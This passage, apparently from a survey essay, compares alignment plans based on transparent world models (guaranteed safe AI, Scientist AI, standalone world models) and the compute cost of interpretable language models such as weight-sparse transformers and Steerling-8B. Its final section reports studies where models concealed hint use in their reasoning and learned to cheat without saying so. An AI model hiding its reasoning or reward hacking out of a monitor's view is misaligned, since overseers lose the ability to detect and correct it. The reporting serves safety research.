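A defender of Sutton could accept nearly all of this. His advice concerns what researchers build into a system, and a general design like attention differs from a hand-written rule about colour or edges. Li argues in a blog post on the bitter lesson that human knowledge "keeps moving upstream" as machines take over lower-level work. Machines took over feature design first, and models now provide many of the labels that people once supplied. Rogers herself quotes Sutton's suggestion that systems which learn from experience may eventually replace language models. Trask objects in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that relearning what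 humanity and evolution already know would be enormously expensive. The defender would reply that the price of computation keeps falling.

This defence is reasonable, but it becomes impossible to refute if all the human knowledge that helped counts as "general" or "upstream" and only the knowledge that failed counts as "built in". For a fair test, the knowledge has to be classified before the results are known. Sutton's essay warned against building in simple ideas about space, yet the PRoPE formula for the relation between cameras later helped a network that draws new views of a scene keep improving as computation increased. That is a counterexample at the scales researchers have tried, although the lesson concerns the long run, which has no definite end.

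### What each explanation predicts

These explanations make different predictions about a structured method that trails an ordinary network today:

| Reason it trails | What should narrow the gap |
|---|---|
| False assumptions | Correcting the assumption; more data alone should widen the gap |
| Unsuitable hardware | Faster routines or different chips |
| A narrow benchmark | Tests of what the structure is for, such as learning from few examples |
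| Lack of effort | Equally careful tuning |

HOG fits the first row, because its features discarded detail that no chip or training method could have recovered. Convolution fits the last row, because it seemed to be losing to transformers until researchers modernised older convolutional networks and trained them at comparable scale. B-cos could belong in either row, and we won't know which until someone puts more effort into tuning it.

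The hardware problem could get worse or better. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips specialised for transformers may lock the field into that architecture. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence chip design, for example by writing software that exploits sparsity. Producing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years when Hooker was writing, so a chip for a structured method without a commercial use would be hard to fund.

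### Methods that no longer count as structured

The record also has a survivorship bias, because people stop thinking of a method as structured once it becomes a standard part of neural networks. LeCun defended convolution in 1989 as knowledge that designers build in, but many people now treat it as part of general-purpose learning. Max pooling is a simplified version of the springs that let parts shift position in a part model, and unrolled networks repeat the steps of older algorithms. A list of discarded methods leaves out all of these, which makes structure look less successful than it was.

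There is also a bias in the other direction. Convolution is famous because it worked, while many other attempts to build knowledge into networks failed, and nobody studied why. The failure of capsule networks was studied carefully partly because Hinton was involved. Anyone proposing a new structured method should compare it with all of these attempts, not just with convolution, but nobody has counted them.

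Absorbing a method into a neural network can also remove what made the method readable. A person could draw a part model's springs and see how far a leg was allowed to move. Max pooling allows similar movement in a modern network, but people usually don't know what the moving feature represents.

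## What do alignment plans based on transparent world models propose?

Some alignment plans require a world model that people can check before trusting it. The best-known are guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI and standalone world models. In vision, researchers could let networks absorb the part model's springs because nobody needed to inspect them afterwards.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

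One of their examples is a self-driving car, for which the procedure might go like this:

1. Engineers write models of the car, the road and the weather, and learn from data how other drivers behave.
2. They write a rulebook that ranks the rules, so that avoiding a pedestrian, for instance, comes before staying in lane.
3. The verifier checks whether the car's driving program obeys the rules in every situation the model allows, or calculates a limit on how often it fails.
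4. On the road, monitors check that the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't.

The driving program can be an ordinary neural network, because a certificate can be valid even if nobody can interpret the system it covers. B-cos and CRATE, by contrast, try to make the network that gives the answers readable. With a certificate, people have to understand the world model and the specification, but they may not have to read the proof, since a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that was very hard to find.

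The plan relies mainly on a model that resembles a forward model but predicts an action's outcome instead of a measurement. The plan also needs named variables, since a rule about pedestrians requires a variable that stands for pedestrians. It doesn't constrain the AI's architecture. Priors matter only where engineers have to learn the model from data.

The proposed world models vary widely in how readable they would be, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is near the bottom. Causal models rank higher, first those generated by machine learning and tested by people against models from the scientific literature, then those fully audited by experts. Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, but the team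 accepts that this may not work for an economy or an ecosystem.

### What a certificate is worth if the model may be wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that a system has at most a one in a million chance of causing serious harm if its world model is right. Suppose also that the model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong in a way that matters, in which case the proof offers no protection. The most that anyone can conclude is

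P(harm) ≤ 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001

or about one in a thousand. Almost all of this comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Improving the proof to one in a billion would lower the total only from 0.001001 to 0.001000, while halving the chance of model error would nearly halve it. A wrong model won't always lead to harm, of course. But even if it did so only one time in ten, the total would be about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the figure on the certificate.

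Model errors also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a system provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model, it will do so in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this guarantees 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours.

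Image priors had the same problem, since even exact minimisation gave disappointing results for stereo vision when the model was misspecified. A better verifier, like a better minimisation program, removes calculation errors but does not correct wrong assumptions.

Vision researchers could discover such errors by comparing their results with real scenes. Errors in a certificate against catastrophe are much harder to discover this way, because the failures that matter should almost never happen. The one-in-a-thousand figure in the example has to come from outside the proof, and in practice it would often be someone's judgement.

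### Is the world too complex to model?

The main criticism of formal guarantees about the physical world is that nobody can model the world accurately enough. Software is easier to prove things about because a program's behavior depends mostly on its code, whereas a household robot's safety also depends on its surroundings, including children, pets and loose rugs.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that greater uncertainty gives a weaker guarantee. This is right, but it covers only the uncertainties the modellers thought of. They also argue that an AI capable of overpowering humanity would have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI's own model could be an unreadable network. It would also need to predict only the effects of the plan it was using, whereas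 a certificate has to cover every way harm could occur.

Finally, they reply more convincingly that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. The squared-gradient prior was easy to refute because its assumptions were explicit. But this is a better reason to use world models to find mistakes than to believe a figure of one in a million.

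People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, since it would amount to a general AI, and they accept that there may be a fundamental trade-off between the two. They propose listing what a person might do, without saying how likely each action is, and requiring safety in every case. This keeps the model simple and makes it more likely to be true, but if the list is long enough, it may be impossible to certify any useful system as safe. For example, if pedestrians might jump in front of a car at any moment, nobody can prove the car safe unless it hardly moves.

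Specifications can also be wrong, because people disagree about what counts as harm. *Safeguarded AI* is the revised plan of a British research programme that has changed course since 2024. In it, Ammann points out that as AI systems take over the proving, more of the trust rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Narrow tasks avoid much of this difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, since a rule about which sequences a machine may produce doesn't require a model of society.

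### Scientist AI

A guarantee about a more general AI would need a much broader world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a way to learn one, called Scientist AI. In June 2025 Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

The core of the system is a predictor that has no goals of its own. The current design has four steps:

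1. Software rewrites the training text to separate facts from claims, so that "the Earth is flat" becomes "this website said that the Earth is flat".
2. A neural network learns to estimate the probability that any given statement is true.
3. For harder questions, a second component proposes statements that might explain the evidence. The network judges how likely they are, and the system averages the predictions that follow from them.
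4. When another AI proposes an action, the system estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

The first step is meant to stop the predictor from imitating people. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat these claims, while Scientist AI would learn more about the people who make them. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explains that using different sentence forms for facts and claims lets people ask what the system believes rather than what a person would say.

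The system should weigh explanations by Bayes' rule, with a prior that favours short ones:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

A theory that takes ten more bits to state therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Suppose that after seeing the data, one theory has 90% of the weight and puts the chance of harm from an action at 0.1%. A second theory has the other 10% and puts the chance at 50%. The average is

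0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051

If the threshold is 1%, the system blocks the action, even though the more likely theory alone would have allowed it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a related approach, which searches for plausible, pessimistic hypotheses and uses them to bound the probability of harm under the true hypothesis. Bengio's 2025 plan applies similar caution to interpreting the safety rules. The system should block an action that would probably break the rules under even one plausible reading.

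Scientist AI relies on readable variables, each a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and on a prior that favours short theories. The system has to learn its forward model of the world, because nobody writes it by hand. Its designers also restrict training so that a prediction's effects on the world can't reward or penalise the predictor, because such feedback could teach it to steer events. This restriction doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of structure.

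*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that systems with a separate world model have done best in games, where people supply the rules, and generally worse when they had to learn the rules themselves. This resembles the record in vision, where engineers kept the physics they already knew. The paper argues that learned world models should work better in future because describing the world takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, for instance, but playing well takes a large network. A system that learned the rules first could generate its own practice data. So far, researchers have tried the proposed methods only on short theories about particular domains.

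Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If all the networks that training could start from were sorted by how well they fit the data, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones at any level of fit. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the limit would be one in ten million. The paper argues that R is tiny because the harms it considers would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because training never rewards the consequences of an answer. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure either number.

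The theorem also has the same gap as a certificate, because it measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the system's data and prior. Bengio and colleagues say it is a separate question whether that reasoner would recognise the relevant hazards. More computation should bring the network closer to the ideal reasoner's answers, but it can't correct a bad prior or supply missing evidence.

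The predictor's reasoning is also only partly readable. The predictor can answer without proposing any statements, which leaves no explanation to read. When it does give an explanation, training penalises statements whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other, which should make a merely plausible explanation harder to maintain. But Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could still hold beliefs it can't put into words.

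### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale. LawZero (2026) announced the largest sum in September, up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany.

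The system itself is at an earlier stage. The July 2026 safety argument lists requirements for the software that separates facts from claims, but gives no finished algorithm. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. One experiment on LawZero's research page found that existing language models can detect when someone has disturbed their internal signals, but this is little evidence about whether Scientist AI would work. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. Until then, nobody can compare Scientist AI with ordinary models as researchers compared AlexNet with its rivals on ImageNet.

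### Standalone world models

Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, proposes extracting a world model that isn't part of any agent. People would study it for knowledge that could reduce the danger from AI, such as how to interpret neural networks fully or how to enhance human intelligence. The method would be:

1. Choose a language that people can already read, such as Python.
2. Collect a large and varied set of data about the world.
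3. Look for the shortest program in that language that reproduces the data exactly.
4. Read the program, much as an engineer learns a huge piece of unfamiliar software.

Ruthenis expects the shortest program to be well organised because repetition takes up space. A program that had to reproduce a million photographs of bicycles could save space by defining a wheel once and referring back to it. A large neural network would take up a lot of space, because the program would have to include every weight. If the best description of the world used concepts nobody had thought of, the program would have to define them in terms of simpler ones, so a reader could start with the familiar definitions and work upwards.

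The plan expects a prior that favours short descriptions to produce readable variables. Computer vision gives some reason to doubt this. Fields of Experts was also an explicit formula, but its filters were hard to name. A penalty on long definitions might help, since Fields of Experts had none. But no algorithm can find the shortest program for every set of data, so a real method would have to settle for a fairly short one, which might be harder to read.

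Ruthenis answers the objection that world models are inherently messy by arguing that people can read their own. People understand a body by breaking it down into organs, tissues and cells, and each step is simple enough to hold in mind. Ruthenis concedes that some human knowledge may be accessible only to intuition. Computer vision suggests that this exception is large, since people recognise a cat at a glance but could not write rules for doing so that worked as well as a trained network.

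Another objection is that symbolic methods have a poor record. Ruthenis blames the way they learned, because it is hard to search through symbolic structures for the right one. The new method could use any kind of search, as long as its output was symbolic. VGGT-Ω offers a partial precedent, since it is an unreadable network that outputs explicit cameras and depths. However, its designers already knew what a camera position was and could train the network on examples, while Ruthenis's method would have to discover its own concepts.

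The agenda is still mostly theory. Ruthenis thinks the mathematics for learning a concept from suitable data is well developed. Recognising a known concept in a new setting has no formal definition yet, and *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* reports that little work has been done on sorting raw data into suitable sets. These problems are also circular, because learning concepts requires sorted data and sorting the data requires knowing some concepts. In an update on the funding site Manifund, Ruthenis says the extraction algorithm would be a powerful optimiser and so potentially dangerous. Ruthenis would want mathematical certainty that it did nothing except turn data into a world model.

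### Do labels make a model readable?

All of these plans need people to know what the variables in a world model stand for. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth argued that this is no easier to know for explicit models than for neural networks. His example is a well-known causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

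The diagram's calculations don't use the labels that make it look easy to read, so replacing every label with a random string would give the same predictions. The same structure could also describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. For Wentworth, interpretability is the task of connecting a model's variables to things in the world, and a label doesn't do that. Checking that a variable called "tree" reliably tracks trees is as hard as checking that a neuron does. An unlabelled network may be safer in one respect, since nobody assumes they understand it.

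Leakage in concept bottlenecks supports this argument, since a concept's value could carry information that its label didn't describe. But Wentworth is not opposed to readable world models. Ruthenis's plan builds on Wentworth's work with David Lorell on identifying concepts that are really present in the data.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees with the main point but thinks the title goes too far, because a model's size affects how easy it is to understand. An explicit model that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people can't really understand either. Byrnes expects that an explicit model scaled up to general intelligence would have billions of unlabelled parts.

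Researchers who favour program synthesis, in which software writes programs to explain data, reply that people design the space of possible programs, and that a program made from meaningful building blocks keeps some of their meaning. They also point to the Unity game engine and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator, large and useful models that people can read even if no single person understands all of either one. These are good counterexamples to the claim that all large models are opaque, but people wrote them piece by piece and named the parts as they went. A program that learned everything from etiquette to mathematical intuition would need many concepts that nobody had named in advance.

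Scientist AI addresses this problem differently, because its labels affect its predictions. The network takes each statement as text input, so replacing "the pavement is wet" with a random string would change its predictions. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that using the same words in many contexts anchors their meaning. Bengio and colleagues more cautiously treat this as an assumption that experiments have to confirm. This approach weakens Wentworth's argument, although a network could still use a word in a slightly different sense from its readers.

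People can test for such differences by changing one variable and seeing whether the predictions change as the label suggests. For example, turning on "sprinkler" should make the model predict wet pavement even in a drought. People could test every variable this way in a small model. If the model were very large, they could start with the variables that the safety specification mentions, such as injury or death, but the predictions for those variables would depend on many others that nobody had tested.

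## What does building interpretability into a language model cost?

Researchers have built two language models whose internal variables people can change one at a time to see whether the predictions change as expected. In both cases, they also measured how much the design reduces training efficiency. This can be expressed as a compute multiplier, the number of times more training computation a constrained model needs to match an unconstrained one. The multiplier is roughly 100 to 1,000 for OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. It seems to be far smaller for Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, mainly because its concept layer constrains the model much less.

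### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every unit in one layer connects to nearly every unit in the next, so tracing a single decision can mean following millions of weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units.

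The models learned to predict Python code. To measure how readable they were, the team wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quote. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the full model did depend on it.

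The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The researchers named these units only after seeing what they responded to, then checked the names by changing the units' values.

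Another circuit let the team predict a mistake. A nested list in Python ends with two closing brackets and a flat list with one. To tell them apart, the circuit detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens (words and pieces of words) so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. As with the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, people read the model and found a fault that routine tests could easily have missed.

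These were favourable examples, because Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied in detail for looking simple. They spent about a researcher's day on each. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, was only partly readable. In 2026 other researchers tested individual weights more systematically by having a language model write a short description of when a weight matters, then checking the description on new text. In sparse transformers, only 12% to 31% of weights had a single description that held up, though this was a larger share than in ordinary transformers.

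In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, widening a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions of code and made its circuits smaller. Training on more code also improved the predictions, but generally made the circuits larger. The team could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 had in 2019. The paper's 2026 listing at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, still describes this as a challenge.

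### Why sparsity is expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is the hardware problem that Hooker described. Graphics chips are fast because they move and multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a table with scattered nonzero weights doesn't divide into such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for multiplying blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Software that skips the zeros has to use the slower circuits. It is still faster overall when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero, but the team's training method could not yet take advantage of this. The program also has to calculate updates for all the weights, including the zeros, to decide which ones to keep.

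Gao and colleagues argue that a chip designed for sparse networks would not remove the whole penalty, because it would need extra room for the wires that carry each weight to the right place and so could never do as much arithmetic in the same space as a chip for dense networks.

Leo Gao has since called the range of 100 to 1,000 quite pessimistic, because the team focused on getting the method to work and put little effort into efficiency. Gao thinks the gap could shrink a lot but doubts that the method will ever match those used to train the strongest models. Gao also doubts that understanding a model this way would reveal enough about how to train better ones to make up for the method's inefficiency, since ordinary efficiency research would probably achieve more for the same effort.

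The method could be useful without matching them. In the post announcing the work, Gao gave the main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size (leogao, 2025). Understanding even a model as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, might help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems think.

The team also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal signals at every layer. When they switched the sparse model's unit for quotation marks from double to single and used the bridges to carry the change over to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These results are early, since both models had only four layers. If the method works on larger models, developers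 could keep the ordinary model and accept the sparsity penalty only in the tool that explains it.

### Steerling-8B's concept layer

Guide Labs kept the inside of the transformer unchanged and modified what happens at the end. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, the company's 8-billion-weight diffusion language model. The model is trained to fill in hidden tokens and generates text in blocks of 64.

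Before training Steerling, the team compiled a library of 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad topics to features of style such as a formal tone. A separate network with about 0.6 billion weights then labelled 1.24 trillion tokens of text with these concepts, which was cheaper than having people do it. At roughly two operations per weight per token, the labelling took about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or about 2% of the computation used to train Steerling.

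For each position in a text, the transformer produces a list of numbers h. The concept layer splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the contribution of the named concepts. Each has its own direction, which the layer multiplies by how strongly it detects the concept. The second part, u, does the same for about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself, and ε is whatever remains. The model scores each possible token y by multiplying h by a list of weights w, so the score splits in the same way:

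score(y) = k·w + u·w + ε·w

Suppose the token "goal" scores 10, with the concept of football contributing 4, other named concepts 1, unnamed concepts 3 and the remainder 2. If football's contribution is set to zero and the rest is held fixed, the score falls to exactly 6.

The three parts always add up exactly to h because ε is defined as the remainder, so the exact sum is not evidence that the concepts are good. If someone swapped the football and cookery detectors, the remainder would change and the sum would still be exact. All of h also reaches the output, so the concept layer doesn't restrict what the model can use, whereas the original concept bottleneck for birds passed on only the concepts.

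Training therefore has to make the split meaningful. It penalises the model for detecting the wrong concepts and for overlap between the named and unnamed parts. It also teaches the model to use the unnamed concepts for what the named ones miss, and sometimes removes the remainder so that the model learns not to depend on it.

Even a perfect split would explain only the last step. Before that, an ordinary transformer determines that football is relevant, much as an ordinary network in BagNet turns a patch of fingers into evidence for a fish. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

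The concept names also vary in quality. The team showed annotators lists of words typical of 100 sampled concepts, without the names. Annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

To see how the concept layer affects scaling, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: a standard model that predicts the next token, a diffusion model like Steerling, and a version of each with the concept layer. Each family had four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes at each budget. The team then fitted a curve to the lowest loss, or prediction error, at each budget C:

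loss = a × C^α

| Family | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

A more negative α means the loss falls faster as computation increases. The team concludes that the concept layer adds a small, fixed offset instead of a penalty that grows with scale.

The measured trends overstate how quickly the models with concepts improve with scale. Each of these models carries the same concept library, which accounts for about 89% of the weights in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling, so the small models have an unusual handicap that shrinks as the models grow. For this reason, the team doesn't believe the trends can be extrapolated. If they could, the models with concepts would gain about 2% on the ordinary next-token models and 4% on the ordinary diffusion models with every tenfold increase in computation, and would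 eventually overtake both.

The experiment also covers a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" the paper mentions. The largest budget in the sweep is about 50 times the smallest, and the budgets tested both with and without concepts span only about a factor of ten. Training Steerling took roughly 250 times the largest budget. At that scale, the team compared it with other groups' models, not with an otherwise identical model without the concept layer.

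A second set of curves estimated the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited data and computation. For next-token models, the estimate was 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them (90% interval 0.49 to 1.59). For diffusion models, it was 2.66 without concepts and 1.94 with them (interval 0.14 to 2.47). The floor should depend mainly on how predictable text is, so it is hard to see how a concept layer could lower it by about a third. The experiments were probably too small to locate the floor. This uncertainty matters because the floor determined which method won in the long run in the invented error curves for structured and learned vision methods.

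The curve with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72. This makes a steeply growing penalty unlikely, but a slowly growing one could easily have gone unnoticed.

The offset was measured in a model that can bypass its concept layer, so one would expect it to be small. To test what happens without the bypass, the team removed the remainder from a model with about 1.5 billion weights. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible of four continuations, accuracy fell from about 36% to 31%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Its loss was also much higher throughout training. The team decided to keep the remainder, partly because nobody knew how this drop in performance would grow in a larger model.

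### Do the concepts become more meaningful?

Madsen and colleagues also found that their four measures of interpretability improved with scale. One measure, the share of the scores that comes from concepts rather than the remainder, reached 88% in Steerling. This is encouraging, but the measure counts both named and unnamed concepts, so a prediction could rate highly while depending mostly on unnamed ones.

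Another measure is how well the tokens favoured by a concept's direction fit the concept's name. A language model scored Steerling at an average of 3.8 out of 5. In smaller trials, the team found that this score depended heavily on how long training supplied the correct labels. The score climbed to about 3.7 when the model received them half of the time, but stalled near 2.6 when the training schedule phased them out early, even though the model was just as capable. Training for accuracy alone did not keep the concepts matched to their names, and a capability test would not have revealed the difference.

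### Problems that small trials missed

Steerling's main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens, and some of its problems had not appeared in smaller trials. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked about halfway through the run and then fell by roughly a quarter. The team attributes the drop to a schedule that masked more and more of the text, leaving the model too little context. In the final third of the run, the named and unnamed concepts also began to carry overlapping information. The heavy masking and the model's increasing reliance on its own concept predictions probably both contributed to this.

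The team then tested whether they could steer the model, meaning change its text by changing a concept. They added the concept's direction to the model's internal signals and had a judge model rate the results from 0 to 2. For comparison, they put the concept's name and description in the prompt instead.

| Method | Concept present | Writing quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, before mid-training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
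| Steering, before mid-training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before mid-training, steering made the concept more prominent but damaged the writing, and it had no effect on about a third of the concepts at any strength. Prompting, which also works on ordinary models, gave a better balance between concept prominence and writing quality.

In mid-training, the model trained on another 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code, a less aggressive masking schedule, and short phases in which it practised responding to added concepts. MMLU rose by about 17 points to 46%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 14% to 44%. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts fell by 19%, and steering scored almost as high as prompting had earlier. In a separate trial, the steering practice had almost no effect on capability. So readability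 and performance improved together, and much of the early weakness came from ordinary training mistakes. Teaching the model to follow instructions later pushed the overlap above its previous peak, so not all of the gains in readability lasted.

### Comparison with other models

After mid-training, Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven tests:

| Model | Average score |
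|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 |

They report that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average score of the other models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The 10% figure is about right, but Steerling scores almost 16 points below OLMo 2, and the two models it beat both date from 2023.

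LLaDA is probably the best comparison, because it is also a diffusion model. It trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, about 1.7 times as many as Steerling, and scored ten points higher. The two were level on HellaSwag. Steerling was furthest behind in general knowledge and mathematics, where its training text and masking schedule had caused problems, so the concept layer may account for only a small part of the gap.

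The gap was wider after both groups had trained their models to follow instructions. On a different set of six tests, Steerling averaged 33.6, about 26% lower than the 45.4 average of five competing models. Differences in instruction data could explain some of this gap too.

### Turning a compute multiplier into a delay

A multiplier is easier to judge as a delay. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that improvements in algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If a readable design needs m times as much computation and efficiency improves g-fold a year, a developer with the same budget can match today's ordinary models after

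log m / log g

years. The last column of the table supposes that budgets also grow threefold a year, which makes g equal to 18.

| Multiplier | Delay from algorithms alone | Delay if budgets also triple yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |
| 10 | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 100 | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 3.9 years | 2.4 years |

Even a multiplier of 1,000 gives a delay of less than four years, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier. But the formula assumes that the multiplier stays the same as models grow. Nobody knows whether it does for weight-sparse transformers, since nobody has made a large one that stayed readable. The formula also assumes that the design benefits from the same improvements as its rivals, but a sparse network can't use software that speeds up the multiplication of dense matrices. Finally, the formula covers only training,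 and a model that takes 100 times as much computation to run is about 100 times as expensive every time someone uses it.

A project can fall further behind than its multiplier suggests, as Steerling did. In 2026 it scored slightly higher than Llama 2, a 2023 model with a fairly similar training budget, so it was about three years behind. At sixfold a year, three years corresponds to a multiplier of more than 200. The scaling experiments don't suggest that the concept layer's multiplier is anywhere near that large. The rest of the gap presumably arose because a small team was training an unfamiliar type of model and made mistakes that larger developers had already learned to avoid.

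### Tools that explain a finished model

Post-hoc tools avoid the training penalty because developers can apply them to the strongest model they have. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 200 papers on finding and altering the parts of a language model that produce a given behaviour.

Madsen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't push a model to develop parts that post-hoc tools can explain. A classifier may find information about a concept in the model's signals even if the model never uses it. They also cite a finding that sparse autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones on two common tests. These objections are serious, but Steerling still partly relies on post-hoc methods. It uses a standard one, integrated gradients, to show which words in a prompt affected an answer. The team improves on this method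 by comparing each word with a hidden token, which the model has learned to treat as missing information. The system suggests where an answer came from by looking for training passages that resemble it, but resemblance doesn't establish that those passages influenced the model.

Anthropic's interpretability team has kept to post-hoc tools but lowered its ambitions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey explained that the team would focus on safety work with nearer-term benefits. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving more tractable. Anthropic is starting to base monitors for its deployed models on these translations, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

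A translation can be fluent but wrong, the same problem concept labels have. But a developer can add a monitor without making the model worse, so monitors are much easier to adopt than a design that is years behind in capability. The remaining burden is running the monitor and dealing with its mistakes.

### Reasoning in words and in hidden vectors

Written reasoning steps, the most widely used readable part of a language model, came from attempts to improve performance. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large model solved many more problems if it wrote out its steps first. Google's PaLM model solved 57% of school mathematics problems this way, up from 18%. A transformer can do only a fixed amount of calculation before producing each token, so writing intermediate results lets it do more calculation before it answers. Developers wanted the written steps because they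 improved the answers, so the alignment tax was in effect negative.

However, the steps aren't a full record of the calculation. Madsen and colleagues point out that nothing in ordinary training forces the text to match the internal process. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. OpenAI researchers found the same year that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach the model to cheat without writing about it. Written reasoning is still useful evidence, particularly on hard tasks where a model needs the text to keep track of its work. But developers can make the reasoning less informative by training the model to write reasoning that looks good.

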